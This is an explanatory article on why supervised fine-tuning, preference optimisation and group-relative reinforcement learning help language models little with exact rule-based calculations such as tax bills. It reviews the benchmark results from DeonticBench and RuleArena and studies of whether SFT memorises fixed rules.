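# Limits of supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation for exact rule-based computation in language models

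## What is rule-based computation, and how are language models trained for it?

Rule-based computation means applying written rules to given facts to derive the one exactly correct answer. People do it when they work out a tax bill from a statute, or the fee for a third suitcase from an airline's policy. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, called the prompt. It can attempt the same work when a user puts the rules and facts into the prompt and asks for the figure. Models often give a figure that is close to the correct one but wrong.

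Developers try to close that gap with further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model attempt a question several times and reinforces its better attempts. Researchers don't yet know how much these methods improve a model's ability to apply rules exactly, or why they help much more on some tasks than on others.

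### Rules in the prompt

An instruction counts as a rule here only if it affects what the right answer is. A shop's ban on refunds for opened goods is a rule because it affects whether a customer gets a refund, while "Reply in under a hundred words" affects only the form of a reply. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *RuleWeaver* and observe that tests of instruction-following mostly measure compliance with format and style.

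Ordinary mathematics problems also have one right answer, but a model learns the rules for them, such as how to add and take percentages, in pretraining. This is the first and largest stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) contrasts these universal rules with the contingent rules in a statute, which the model has to take from the documents it is given. Statutory rules are contingent because a legislature could have chosen different ones, such as a different threshold, and may change them next year.

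In *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) write that a law is "declared exactly once", whereas language models learn most of what they know from patterns that recur across many texts. Their dataset, SARA, pairs simplified sections of the US tax code with short invented cases. A program they wrote by hand in Prolog, a logic programming language, solved every case, which shows that the rules and facts determine the answers. The neural models of the time did about as well as always guessing the same answer, and their scores hardly changed when the researchers removed the statutes from the input.

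Later test designers have tried to prevent remembered knowledge from helping. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote material such as the legal system of a fictional country. Ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks when given this material, while a model tested without it solved under 1%. *RuleWorld*, the test set in *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), contains rules that contradict common sense, such as a rule that anything entering a forest catches fire.

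Remembered knowledge can also do damage. Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025), in *TaxCalcBench*, gave models the data for complete US tax returns. In one case the taxable income was $26,000, and Claude Opus 4 applied the familiar percentages for each band of income and got $2,789. The official instructions require a lookup table for incomes under $100,000, and the table entry is $2,792. The table works in bands of $50 and charges everyone in a band the tax due at its midpoint. The model's arithmetic was flawless and its method was the one most people would describe, but the return was wrong by $3. (This test relied partly on what the models had learned about tax law, so it is a neighbour of rule-based computation more than a pure case of it.)

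### A worked example

Suppose an invented tax law has these provisions:

- Tax is 10% of the first $20,000 of taxable income and 25% of anything above that.
- Taxable income is income minus a deduction of $5,000.
- The deduction shrinks by $50 for each $1,000, or part thereof, by which income exceeds $60,000.

A taxpayer has an income of $63,500, which exceeds the threshold by $3,500. The excess is three full thousands and part of a fourth, so the reduction applies four times and totals $200. The deduction is therefore $4,800, and taxable income is $58,700. The tax is $2,000 on the first $20,000 and $9,675 on the remaining $38,700, for a total of $11,675.

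A reader who misses "or part thereof" counts three steps instead of four. A reader could also mistake $50 per $1,000 for a continuous 5% rate.

| Reading of the reduction | Reduction | Deduction | Taxable income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps (correct) | $200 | $4,800 | $58,700 | $11,675.00 |
| Three steps | $150 | $4,850 | $58,650 | $11,662.50 |
| Smooth 5% | $175 | $4,825 | $58,675 | $11,668.75 |

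The clause is based on a real one. Under the U.S. Code's *Child tax credit* (2020), the credit falls by $50 for each $1,000 "(or fraction thereof)" of income above a threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *The Child Tax Credit* (2025) includes the quoted words in its table of parameters but omits them from its prose explanation. The Tax Policy Center summarises the reduction as 5 percent of income over the threshold. Both summaries are adequate for a general reader, but a model that had learned the summary and relied on it, even with the statute in the prompt, would give the answer in the bottom row of the table.

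### What a near miss is worth

Whether $11,662.50 counts as a failure depends on the scoring rule, which has become stricter. Holzenberger and colleagues originally accepted any figure that missed the true tax by less than $5,000 or 10% of that tax, whichever was larger, a margin they modelled on the tax code's definition of a "substantial understatement" of income tax. An error of $12.50 would have passed. Jurayj and colleagues, working with a later release of the same dataset, require a match to the nearest dollar, so both wrong rows of the table score zero, the same as a blank answer.

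Scores are much lower under the stricter standard. In tests by Bock and colleagues, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of the evaluated lines right but only 32% of whole returns. Allowing an error of up to $5 per line would have raised the second figure to 52%. Much newer models show the same gap. On *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab in which agents fill in a return and question a simulated taxpayer, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on key fields, at 91.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of returns with every key field right, at 64.0%.

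This is partly because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. If an answer depends on four steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all four right only 66% of the time.

### Four jobs inside one answer

The tax example contains four jobs that can fail separately.

**Finding the rule** requires the reader to notice that the reduction applies and to take in its exact wording. A reader who misses the phrase "or part thereof" fails at this step.

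**Extracting the facts.** A real case rarely gives the income as a single figure. A salary of $61,000 might appear in one sentence and $2,500 of freelance income in another. Someone who overlooks the freelance work will apply the right law to an income that is $2,500 too low.

The law requires comparing income with the $60,000 threshold before subtracting the deduction. Someone who subtracts the $5,000 deduction first gets $58,500, wrongly concludes that no reduction applies, and calculates a tax of $11,625.

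**Calculating.** What remains is arithmetic: 25% of $38,700 is $9,675.

Researchers break rule-based computation down in different ways. According to *Reframing Tax Law Entailment as Analogical Reasoning* (2024), the second version of *SARA* split statutory reasoning into four sequential tasks to avoid doing it all in one step. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) sort errors into wrong rules, wrong facts, faulty numbers and programming bugs. In *RULEARENA*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024) score finding rules, applying them and reaching the final answer separately, which shows differences that a single accuracy figure near zero would hide. On their easiest tax problems, Llama-3.1 70B applied 99% of the relevant rules, and 83% of its rule applications were correct, but it reached the right total in only 1% of cases. On baggage fees, GPT-4o had a different weakness, applying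 only 62% of the relevant rules.

These are 2024 models, and the strongest systems now have less trouble with calculation. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), which covers research questions in US corporate tax, numerical work was the easiest category for nearly every model, with a top score of 88%. No model scored above 74% in the category that includes deciding which rules and rulings apply. Applying rules in the right order also remains difficult. Yu and colleagues built scenarios that each depend on five complex rules, and found that models often failed to track how one rule's result fed into another. The best model earned about half the available marks.

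### How a model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The system picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the resulting number follows from the rules. If the model writes "three steps" at the start of the tax calculation, every later token builds on that, and even correct arithmetic will then produce $11,662.50.

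A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, and the model can use this reasoning to produce that answer. A model that answers immediately must choose the first digits of "11,675" without having written out the deduction or taxable income. Jurayj and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with versions of the same base models that developers had trained to write long chains of thought. On the 100 *SARA* tax calculations, the number of correct direct answers rose from 13 to 38 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 22 to 74 for DeepSeek's much larger model. The paired models differ in their training as well as in the length of their reasoning, so the gain can't be attributed to the written steps alone.

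The prompt also affects how well a model performs. In zero-shot prompting, the user supplies the rules, the facts and the question. In few-shot prompting, the user adds a few solved cases. When Zhou and colleagues added one solved example to their easiest baggage problems, GPT-4o's share of correct answers rose from 2% to 32%, and the share of relevant rules it applied rose from 62% to 89%. The example was only in the prompt, and the model was not trained on it. Any claim that training has improved a model therefore needs a comparison using the same kind of prompt.

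### What each kind of training changes

Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers it uses to compute its probabilities. All three methods below make some continuations more likely and others less likely. They differ in where the continuations come from and in what determines which ones become more likely.

Supervised fine-tuning starts from prompts paired with example answers. For a prompt *x* and an example answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, with *T* tokens in all, the loss is

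$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where *θ* stands for the parameters and *p* for the probability the model gives to the next token of the example, having seen the prompt and the example up to that point. Training lowers the average of this sum over many examples. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss; one to which it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3. In words, the loss measures how much the example answer surprises the model, token by token, and training reduces the surprise. The formula has no term for whether the final figure is right. In a worked solution to the tax example, the token "four" in "four steps" carries the same weight in the sum as any "the", although the whole answer hangs on it.

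Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In the tax example, one solution might end in $11,675 and the other in $11,662.50. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model, and makes the largest updates for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) designed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of older preference training, without using a separate model to score answers or sampling new answers during training.

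Group-relative reinforcement learning needs questions and a way to score answers, but no example solutions. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each complete answer is called a rollout. Suppose it writes eight, and the two that reach the correct answer, $11,675, get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. Training then makes those two rollouts more likely, because their reward is above the group's average of 0.25, and the other six less likely. The model learns from text it wrote itself, including any reasoning before the answer.

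### Human preferences and automatic checks

The scores in reinforcement learning can come from people or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, so that the more one answer outscores another, the more likely a person is to prefer it. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, and penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model.

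A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's tax figure with the known correct amount. The choice of reward is separate from the choice of training method. An automatic check can supply preference pairs for DPO by marking one answer right and the other wrong, and GRPO can use scores from a reward model instead of a check.

A preference is relative, so a person shown two wrong results, $11,662.50 and $11,668.75, can still pick the one with the clearer explanation, and training will favour it, whereas a check gives both zero. The person may also miss the errors, because finding them requires redoing the calculation with the statute at hand. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, where no single answer is correct and human judgement is a natural standard.

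An automatic check can also miss errors, because it compares only the results. If the taxpayer's income were instead exactly $63,000, the excess would be three full thousands with no remainder, so the correct reading, the three-step misreading and the smooth 5% calculation would all give a deduction of $4,850 and a tax of $11,537.50. A model that has not learned what "or part thereof" means would still receive the full reward.

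## What happened when fine-tuning was tested on tax and baggage-fee rules?

Dou and colleagues tested all three kinds of training as part of *DeonticBench*, their April 2026 benchmark for reasoning about what written rules require, permit or forbid. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. With worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy on hard baggage-fee cases rose from 15.9% to 60.4%. Its accuracy on hard tax bills stayed below 10% under every combination of training and prompt.

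### The tasks

DeonticBench has 6,232 tasks in five sets. Each task comes with the rules it needs.

| Task set | What the model has to work out | All tasks | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts (SARA Numeric) | The tax a person owes, in dollars | 100 | 35 |
| Tax claims (SARA Binary) | Whether a statement about a case follows from the statute | 276 | 30 |
| Baggage fees (Airline) | The cost of a ticket and bags, in dollars | 300 | 80 |
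| Housing | A yes-or-no question about a state's housing law | 5,314 | 78 |
| Immigration appeals (USCIS-AAO) | Whether the appeals office accepted or dismissed a case | 242 | 28 |

The two tax sets come from SARA, the dataset of simplified tax sections and invented cases. In one case, a widow named Alice has an income of $236,422 in 2017 and pays six farm workers $5,012 each. The correct answer is $68,844, which depends on Alice still counting as a surviving spouse because her husband died the year before. The answer also includes $1,804 for a 6% employer's tax on the wages.

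The baggage cases come from RuleArena. Zhou and colleagues took ten rules from American Airlines' published policy and generated 300 problems by randomly choosing a cabin class, route, ticket price and set of bags. They wrote scripts that apply the rules to calculate the correct totals. The problems have three levels of difficulty, set by the number of bags, and accuracy falls at each level. With one solved example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B, a larger relative of the model in the training experiment, got 19% of the easiest problems right, 10% of the middle ones and 1% of the hardest.

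Dou and colleagues tested a model on each task in three modes. In direct mode, the model answers in ordinary language. In the other two, it writes a Prolog program that states the rules and facts, and the SWI-Prolog interpreter runs it and prints the answer. One of these Prolog modes is few-shot, with one or two worked Prolog examples in the prompt, and the other is zero-shot, with none. The interpreter does the arithmetic in both, so a wrong total means that the program misstates something, such as a rule, a fact or a threshold.

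Every task also has a reference program written by OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers kept a program only if it ran without errors within 20 seconds and printed the known answer. Human experts checked a sample from the first batch for missing rules and altered facts. A program that misstates a rule can still pass the automatic check if the mistake doesn't affect the answer.

To find hard tasks, the researchers had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write a program for every task twice. Any task with at least one failure became a candidate, and people then removed the noisy or ambiguous ones. The researchers reserved some of the remaining tasks for testing and returned the others to the training pool. All scores below are for the reserved tasks.

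A dollar answer counts as correct if it is within $1 of the true figure. The other three sets use macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives each of the two possible answers equal weight. If a program crashes or an answer is unreadable, it is recorded as −$1 on dollar questions and as the opposite of the truth on yes-or-no questions, so it counts as wrong. A model can therefore score far below the roughly 50 that random guessing would earn on a balanced set.

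### How the researchers trained the model

Dou and colleagues trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, following the sequence in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models. They also trained a version without DPO. All training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

For supervised fine-tuning, each training example paired the rules and facts of a case with its reference program. Training made three passes over the examples.

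For DPO, the better answer in each pair was the reference program, and the worse one was the output of the original Qwen model, before fine-tuning, for the same case. This way of making pairs comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). According to *Olmo 3*, the difference in quality between the two answers matters most, and neither has to be especially good. Training made one pass through the pairs.

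**Reinforcement learning.** The researchers used Dr. GRPO. The model wrote five rollouts for each case, and each rollout's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, was its reward minus the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} R_j$$

Ordinary GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO leaves out that step and the division by answer length.

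A program that ran and printed exactly the right answer earned a reward of 1. A program that ran and printed a wrong answer earned 0, as did a response with no program in it or a program that timed out. A program that failed to run could earn partial credit, depending on how closely its predicates matched those of the reference program. (Predicates are the named relations from which a Prolog program is built, such as one linking a person and a year to an income.) If *S* is the set of predicates in the model's program and *S*\* the set in the reference program, the reward was

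$$R = 0.2 \times \frac{|S \cap S^*|}{|S \cup S^*|}$$

so that a broken program with all the right predicates, and no others, earned 0.2.

No human preferences entered the training at any stage, although Dou and colleagues refer to "RLHF-based methods" when they sum up the results.

### Results

| Task set | Prompt | Untrained | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + Dr. GRPO | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
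| Tax amounts (% correct) | Few-shot | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| | Zero-shot | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| | Direct | 4.4 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Baggage fees (% correct) | Few-shot | 15.9 | 53.5 | 58.0 | 55.2 | 60.4 |
| | Zero-shot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| | Direct | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Tax claims (macro-F1) | Few-shot | 29.1 | 41.6 | 43.1 | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| | Zero-shot | 18.2 | 26.4 | 41.6 | 51.6 | 46.4 |
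| | Direct | 62.8 | 64.7 | 61.1 | 56.0 | 59.2 |
| Housing (macro-F1) | Few-shot | 35.1 | 42.0 | 44.2 | 41.0 | 43.0 |
| | Zero-shot | 30.9 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 42.3 |
| | Direct | 24.3 | 32.3 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 28.5 |
| Immigration appeals (macro-F1) | Few-shot | 10.3 | 35.0 | 45.7 | 40.8 | 46.4 |
| | Zero-shot | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.7 | 40.3 | 48.4 |
| | Direct | 36.1 | 55.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 54.2 |

The baggage results don't fit Dou and colleagues' main conclusion, which they state in a heading: "Fine-tuning improves classification but not numeric reasoning." A baggage fee is a number, with the same $1 tolerance as a tax bill, and the rise from 15.9% to 60.4% is the largest in the table. The researchers cite this result instead as evidence that reinforcement learning adds something to SFT.

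The claim about classification also needs qualifying. On tax claims, training mostly brought the scores of the model's programs closer to what the untrained model already scored by answering directly. Scores rose in both program-writing modes, but they started well below the untrained model's direct-answer score of 62.8, and no trained version scored above 64.7 in any mode.

After training, the best score in any mode rose by 44.5 points for baggage fees, 13.0 for immigration appeals, 9.1 for housing, 5.5 for tax amounts and 1.9 for tax claims. Choosing the best mode after seeing the results inflates the scores both before and after training. The results better support the narrower conclusion that training greatly improved the model's baggage-fee programs when the prompt contained an example, but had no clear effect on tax amounts.

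### Why the baggage gain depends on an example

Without a worked example, the trained models got at most 0.3% of the baggage cases right. Much stronger models also scored poorly without examples, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 5.7% and GPT-5.2 at 2.5%. With examples, they scored 85.8% and 77.9%, respectively.

A worked example can show a model how to choose which bags travel free and how to combine fees, as one of the benchmark's cases suggests. Linda flies Business Class from Charlotte to Phoenix with four checked bags, two of which travel free. A free bag can weigh more than a paid one before an overweight charge applies, so the total depends on which two bags count as free. The reference program tries every possible pair and takes the lowest total, $1,166, in which a 54-pound backpack is one of the free bags. If Linda had to pay for that backpack, the total would be $70 higher. The program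 also charges the larger of a bag's oversize and overweight fees instead of adding them together.

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) ran into the same ambiguity when they translated RuleArena's baggage policy into formal logic for *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*. Their solver found two or three permissible outcomes in 94 of the 300 cases, so they had to add an instruction to choose the cheapest.

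But this explanation is incomplete for the trained models. SFT could have included as many as 220 baggage programs, all based on the same airline's policy, and a model that had learned the policy's conventions from them shouldn't need another example in the prompt. The trained models could use whatever they learned only when the prompt contained a similar program.

### What the confidence intervals support

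Dou and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each score. They calculated these by drawing 1,000 new test sets from the original cases, allowing repeats, and randomly picking one of the model's three or four answers to each case.

With only 35 hard tax cases, each case counts for almost 3 percentage points. The best tax result, 9.9% for SFT with direct answers, amounts to about three and a half cases, and its interval runs from 0 to 20.0%. The untrained model scored 4.4% in the same mode, with an interval from 0 to 11.5%. SFT may therefore have doubled the model's accuracy on tax amounts, left it unchanged or reduced it. By the usual formula for comparing two independent groups, detecting a true rise from 4.4% to 9.9% with 80% power would take about 340 cases per model, but the benchmark has only 100 tax-amount cases in all.

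The intervals do show that every trained version remained far behind the strongest models. GPT-5.2-Codex, without this training, scored 45.8% on the tax amounts in zero-shot mode, with an interval from 31.5% to 62.9%. No trained version's interval extends above 20.0%.

The baggage gain is much clearer. In few-shot mode, the intervals for the untrained model (8.8% to 23.8%) and the model after SFT (42.5% to 65.0%) don't overlap. Adding DPO and reinforcement learning raised the score by another 6.9 points, or five or six cases out of 80. The interval for all three methods together, 50.0% to 71.2%, overlaps heavily with the interval for SFT alone.

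The only other row with a clear gap between the untrained model and a trained one is few-shot immigration appeals, where the untrained model's interval ends at 21.0 and the interval for SFT with DPO starts at 28.2. Any two trained versions have overlapping intervals in every row. The results therefore support the claim that SFT helped on baggage fees, but they don't establish that DPO or Dr. GRPO improved on SFT, or which of the two worked better.

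Two methods can perform differently even if their intervals overlap. All the versions answered the same cases, so a case-by-case comparison could detect smaller differences. But the intervals don't reflect how much the scores would change if the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed.

### Could the recipe explain the weak results?

Dou and colleagues didn't test alternative training settings, so the possible explanations below are inferences from the settings they published, not findings of their paper.

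After the researchers set aside the hard subset, at most 65 tax-amount cases remained for training, compared with 5,236 housing cases. If the training mix followed the benchmark's proportions, tax amounts made up about 1% of it. Baggage fees made up less than 4%, but performance on them improved a great deal.

The SFT examples went straight from the rules and facts to a finished program, with no written reasoning in between. A model trained this way gets no practice in working out, say, whether Alice is a surviving spouse before it writes any code. Written reasoning does seem to matter on these tax cases. In the comparison by Jurayj and colleagues, models trained to write long chains of thought, including a Qwen model of the same size, did far better than their ordinary counterparts.

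SFT used sequences of at most 8,000 tokens. Nair and colleagues measured RuleArena's zero-shot baggage prompt at about 11,600 tokens. If DeonticBench's baggage prompts are about as long, they would not have fitted, and the model may have trained on truncated rules. That could help explain why it needed an example at test time.

The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, was 7 × 10⁻⁸ for DPO, about 1,400 times smaller than for SFT. The experiments in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tried three learning rates for DPO, including this one. According to the *LoRA Primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and people often forget to raise it when they switch. Dou and colleagues' SFT rate is ten times the highest SFT rate in those experiments, which would fit such an adjustment,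 but their DPO rate shows no such increase. If the earlier experiments trained all the parameters, Dou and colleagues' DPO rate was probably too low.

The DPO stage was also short. With 32 pairs per update and one pair per training case, a single pass would take fewer than 190 updates. The zero-shot score on tax claims rose from 26.4 to 41.6 after DPO, so the stage may still have had some effect, but with 30 cases the rise could be chance.

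During reinforcement learning, the model's responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. The reference programs for the hard tax cases average 1,236 tokens, though that count uses a different tokenizer, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. A correct program can also be shorter than the reference. But the limit could cut off a program of the reference length, and an unfinished program can't earn the full reward.

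On the hard tax cases in zero-shot mode, the SFT version wrote a correct program 2.2% of the time, which left too few successes to learn from. At that rate, about one in ten groups of five rollouts would contain a correct program. At the SFT version's few-shot rate on baggage fees, 53.5%, nearly every group would. The training cases were easier on average than the test cases, so the proportions during training were probably higher for both tasks.

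The partial reward for programs that crash can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose that four of the five rollouts run but print the wrong tax, and the fifth crashes. The crashed program and the reference program have ten predicates each and share eight. Together they have twelve different predicates, so the crashed program earns 0.2 × 8/12, or about 0.13, while the other four earn nothing. The group's average is about 0.03, so training makes the crashed program more likely and the four working ones less likely, even if the only error in one of them is a misread threshold.

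Using Dr. GRPO limits the damage. The crashed program's advantage is about 0.11, compared with 0.8 for a single correct program in a group of otherwise worthless ones. Ordinary GRPO would divide each advantage by its group's standard deviation, making both 2.0, so training would reinforce the crash as strongly as a correct answer.

LoRA is less likely to be the reason the gains from reinforcement learning were small. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even when it adds few parameters.

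These problems could explain why DPO and Dr. GRPO added so little to SFT. They are a less convincing explanation of the gap between tax and baggage, because most affected both tasks. The exceptions are the small number of tax examples and, perhaps, the cap on program length.

### Later work on the same tasks

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these training runs, or any other training run on DeonticBench. The project page lists one follow-up, by Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, which gives models tools for searching the statutes without new training. It shows how much the choice of starting model matters. Qwen3.5-35B, a newer open model with a similar total number of parameters, got 34% of the hard tax amounts right by answering directly, more than three times the best score of any fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B.

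Nair and colleagues tested all 300 of RuleArena's baggage cases and got much higher scores without fine-tuning any model. They had Claude Opus 4.7 translate the airline's policy into a logic program once. Then, for each case, a second model extracted only the facts, such as the weight of each bag, and a solver applied the rules. Accuracy was 94% with Qwen2.5-72B, 97% with Llama 3.3 70B and 100% with GPT-OSS-120B, but only 61% with the much smaller Granite 4.1 8B. Qwen2.5-72B got 1% right when it answered from the full policy without an example, so extracting the facts was evidently not its main difficulty.

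The comparison with DeonticBench is less one-sided than Nair and colleagues suggest. They say earlier attempts to have models write programs for these cases reached no more than 40%, but that is the best zero-shot score among DeonticBench's main results. With worked examples, o3 reached 90.8% on the hard subset. Nair and colleagues' method also did much worse on RuleArena's tax problems, scoring 31% with all four models. The identical scores suggest that the errors came from the shared logic program, not from the models extracting the facts.

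Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Sequent-Prover*, where they also combined SFT and DPO to teach models to write programs for a solver, in this case Z3. Their training examples were whole attempts at a problem, including written reasoning, the solver's error messages and the model's corrections. They kept an attempt as a good example only if it reached the right answer and its program ran, reflected the problem and was non-trivial. For DPO, they paired these with failed attempts and with attempts that reached the right answer through a weak program.

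Ganguly and colleagues raised the share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved on all four attempts from 64.1% to 89.2% with SFT, and to 91.7% with DPO. Their 37 benchmarks include neither DeonticBench nor RuleArena, and most of the tasks are multiple choice. Before fine-tuning, the model had already solved 97.0% of the problems at least once in four attempts. The training therefore made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve some of the time, whereas Qwen2.5-32B started with almost no correct answers on the hard tax cases.

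## Does supervised fine-tuning teach the rule or the training examples?

In the baggage-fee experiments, every training case and every test case used the same airline's policy. A model could do well either by reading the policy in the prompt and applying it, or by learning what answers under that policy look like and ignoring the text. To tell the two apart, researchers change the rule after training and see whether the model's answers change with it. This is a kind of out-of-distribution test, which uses problems that differ systematically from the training problems.

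The best-known tests of this kind are in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), where RL stands for reinforcement learning. Later studies have shown that many of the failures in these tests depend on what the training examples contain.

### A card game and a street map

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model is given four playing cards and must write a formula that equals 24 and uses each card's number exactly once. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt includes the values that apply in each case.

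Suppose the cards are an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. If the king counts as 10, one solution is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24. If it counts as 13, the same formula gives 33, so the model has to use a different one, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24.

In the second task, navigation, the model receives instructions for a walk through a city and chooses one action at a time. In training, it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "north". In the test, it has to say "left" or "right" instead. In the text version, a typical instruction is "Turn right to face north", which contains the correct word under either rule.

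Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts text and images. They first trained it with SFT to produce answers in the required format. They then trained two copies of the resulting model with equal computation, one with more SFT and the other with reinforcement learning.

The study used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for reinforcement learning, rather than GRPO. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. The model got several attempts at each problem. After each attempt, a program returned a reward and a short message indicating whether the answer was right, and the model tried again with its earlier attempts in the prompt. In the card game it had up to five attempts, and solving the hand on any of them counted as a success.

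| Test with the changed rule | Starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The most striking result is in text navigation, where the starting model already chose the right action 80.8% of the time under the new rule. Further SFT almost eliminated that ability.

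The evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is weaker. It improved the model's score on the text card game by 3.5 points, but the model still failed 85% of the hands. In a separate comparison, the gain from reinforcement learning rose from 0.48 points when the model had one attempt to 5.99 points when it had ten.

The navigation figures measure accuracy on single steps, which is higher than accuracy on whole routes. If errors were independent, a model with 91.8% accuracy per step would complete a ten-step route without error about 42% of the time. In the image version, the model completed no more than 1% of routes after either kind of training.

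The card test also changes the rule and the arithmetic at the same time. Under the training rule no card is worth more than 10, so a king worth 13 requires arithmetic with a card value that did not appear in training. A model could interpret the new rule correctly and still fail to find a formula.

Chu and colleagues considered whether their training data caused the drop in performance on the changed rule. Their SFT examples were all correct first attempts, so they tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and the checking program's messages. Performance still fell, and they attributed the memorisation to "the fundamental nature of SFT training". But the new examples apparently all kept the original rule, which gave the jack, queen and king the same value.

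Reinforcement learning didn't make up for missing or excessive SFT, either. It failed without SFT because the model's rambling answers gave the checking program nothing to score. It also failed when the model had already been through so much SFT that its accuracy per step under the new rule was below 1%.

### Testing whether the model reads the rule

In October 2025, Lin, Sang and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They repeated the card experiment with two other open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. Their first SFT examples contained answers but no reasoning.

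After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen solved 98% of Sokoban puzzles when the commands were "up", "down", "left" and "right", as in training, but none when the prompt gave the commands new names.

A score of zero has two possible explanations. The model may have lost the ability to solve the puzzle, or it may have found the right move and called it by the old name. Lin and colleagues separated these with what they call a fake environment:

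1. They train the model on prompts in which the commands are always "up", "down", "left" and "right".
2. In the test, the prompt tells the model to answer with numbers instead, such as 1 for up and 2 for down.
3. The scoring program keeps the old rule. It accepts "up" and rejects "1".

A model scores zero on this test if it follows the new rule in the prompt, and does as well as it did in training if it ignores that rule. Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, so both could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the stated rule.

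When the prompt stated new card values but the scoring used the old ones, Llama solved 68% of hands in the card game, close to its 71% under the training rule. Qwen solved only 1%, so it wasn't simply keeping the old values. Qwen solved 23% to 25% of hands when the jack, queen and king were all worth 5 or all worth 7, compared with 61% under the training rule. Ignoring the prompt therefore explains the losses in three of the four combinations of model and task, but not Qwen's losses in the card game.

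Lin and colleagues also tracked how often the models' answers, correct or not, obeyed the new instructions. This share was high at the start of training and then fell quickly, except for Qwen in the card game. Similarly, in the navigation task, the starting model could follow the new rule but lost that ability during SFT.

### Why a fixed rule teaches nothing

The SFT loss shows why this can happen. Write *c* for the cards, *r* for the rule in the prompt and *y* for the example answer. If every training prompt contains the same rule, *r*₀, the loss is the average of

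$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid c, r_0)$$

over the examples. The formula contains no probability for an answer under any other rule. One model might look up the king's value in the prompt each time, while another always treats a king as 10. If they give the same answers under *r*₀, they have the same loss, and training has no reason to favour the first.

Once the rule varies between examples, the two models no longer have the same loss. The ace, 3, 6 and king need one formula when the king is worth 10 and another when it is worth 13. A model that ignores the rule can't give a high probability to the right answer in both cases.

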